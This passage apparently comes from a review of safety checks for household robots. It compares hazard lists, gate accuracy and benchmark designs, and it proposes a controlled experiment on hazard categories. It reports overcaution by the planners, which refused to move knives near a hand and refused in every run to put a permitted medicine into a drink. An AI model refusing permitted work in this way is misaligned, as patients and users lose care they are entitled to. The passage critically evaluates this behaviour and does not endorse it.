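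LEASH is therefore good evidence that a list can work for the hazards it covers. The simulated tasks include putting a plastic bag in a crib, a hazard most other lists would miss. But the policy has no rule about drowning, and the tests don't show how the robot would handle an unlisted danger.

The gates' false alarms are mostly unmeasured. Zhu and colleagues report that the action and commit gates were right 98% to 100% of the time, but they counted only actions that the gates approved. The robot never carried out the rejected actions, so nobody knows how many were safe. The task gate, which the researchers could score fully, was right 81% of the time in simulation and 67% to 73% of the time on the physical robot.

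Some needless caution came from the planners. With the gates in place, the four best planners each completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks safely and failed the same two, which were to move a cleaver past a person's hand and to put a small knife down near it. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started work at once. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also refused to put a permitted sleeping pill or other medicine into someone's drink in all 15 simulated runs, with or without the gates. A care robot that refused in this way could leave a patient without treatment.

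### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only the categories while keeping the model the same. Choi and colleagues trained several models on one set of seven categories. Yin and colleagues, who made RoboShackles, cut one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.9% to 9.7% by training it on six categories, but they also tried no other set. Their test clips were all hazardous, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

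Other studies have isolated different factors. *GuardianBench* (2026) keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction to test whether a model's verdict depends on what the robot is about to do. It grades risk by severity and likelihood, not by type of injury. Lai and colleagues had five models write test cases with and without access to records of real incidents. Human judges preferred the cases based on records, with one score rising from 0.56 to 0.69. This result supports using injury records to write scenarios, but a designer can do that with any set of categories.

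The existing results therefore can't show whether categories based on injury records helped EMBGuard. Its improvement could have come from 15,100 labelled examples of any sensible kind, or from the matched pairs of safe and dangerous scenes. It is equally possible that the seven categories were too coarse and that better ones would have helped. Comparing EMBGuard's score with LEASH's wouldn't settle this either, because the two differ in their models, their tasks and what they count as an error.

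A fair experiment would train one model several times on the same pictures with the same yes-or-no labels. One version would learn no categories, another SafeAgentBench's ten, another EMBGuard's seven, and another the injury-based categories, which are the forms of energy plus a lack of air, warmth or water. A final version would get randomly shuffled categories, to test whether predicting any second label improves the verdicts. The researchers would have to compare the versions by missed dangers and false alarms rather than by how often they name the right category, since choosing correctly among ten categories is harder than choosing among five.

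The test scenes would need to come from a source that none of the lists had shaped, such as new injury reports mixed with ordinary chores. Otherwise the list that shaped the scenes would have an advantage, as LEASH's rules probably did. The test would also have to be larger than EMBGuard's. With 329 scenes, two versions would have to differ by nearly eight points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Judging both on the same scenes would lower that figure somewhat. With 2,000 scenes, a difference of about three points would be enough.
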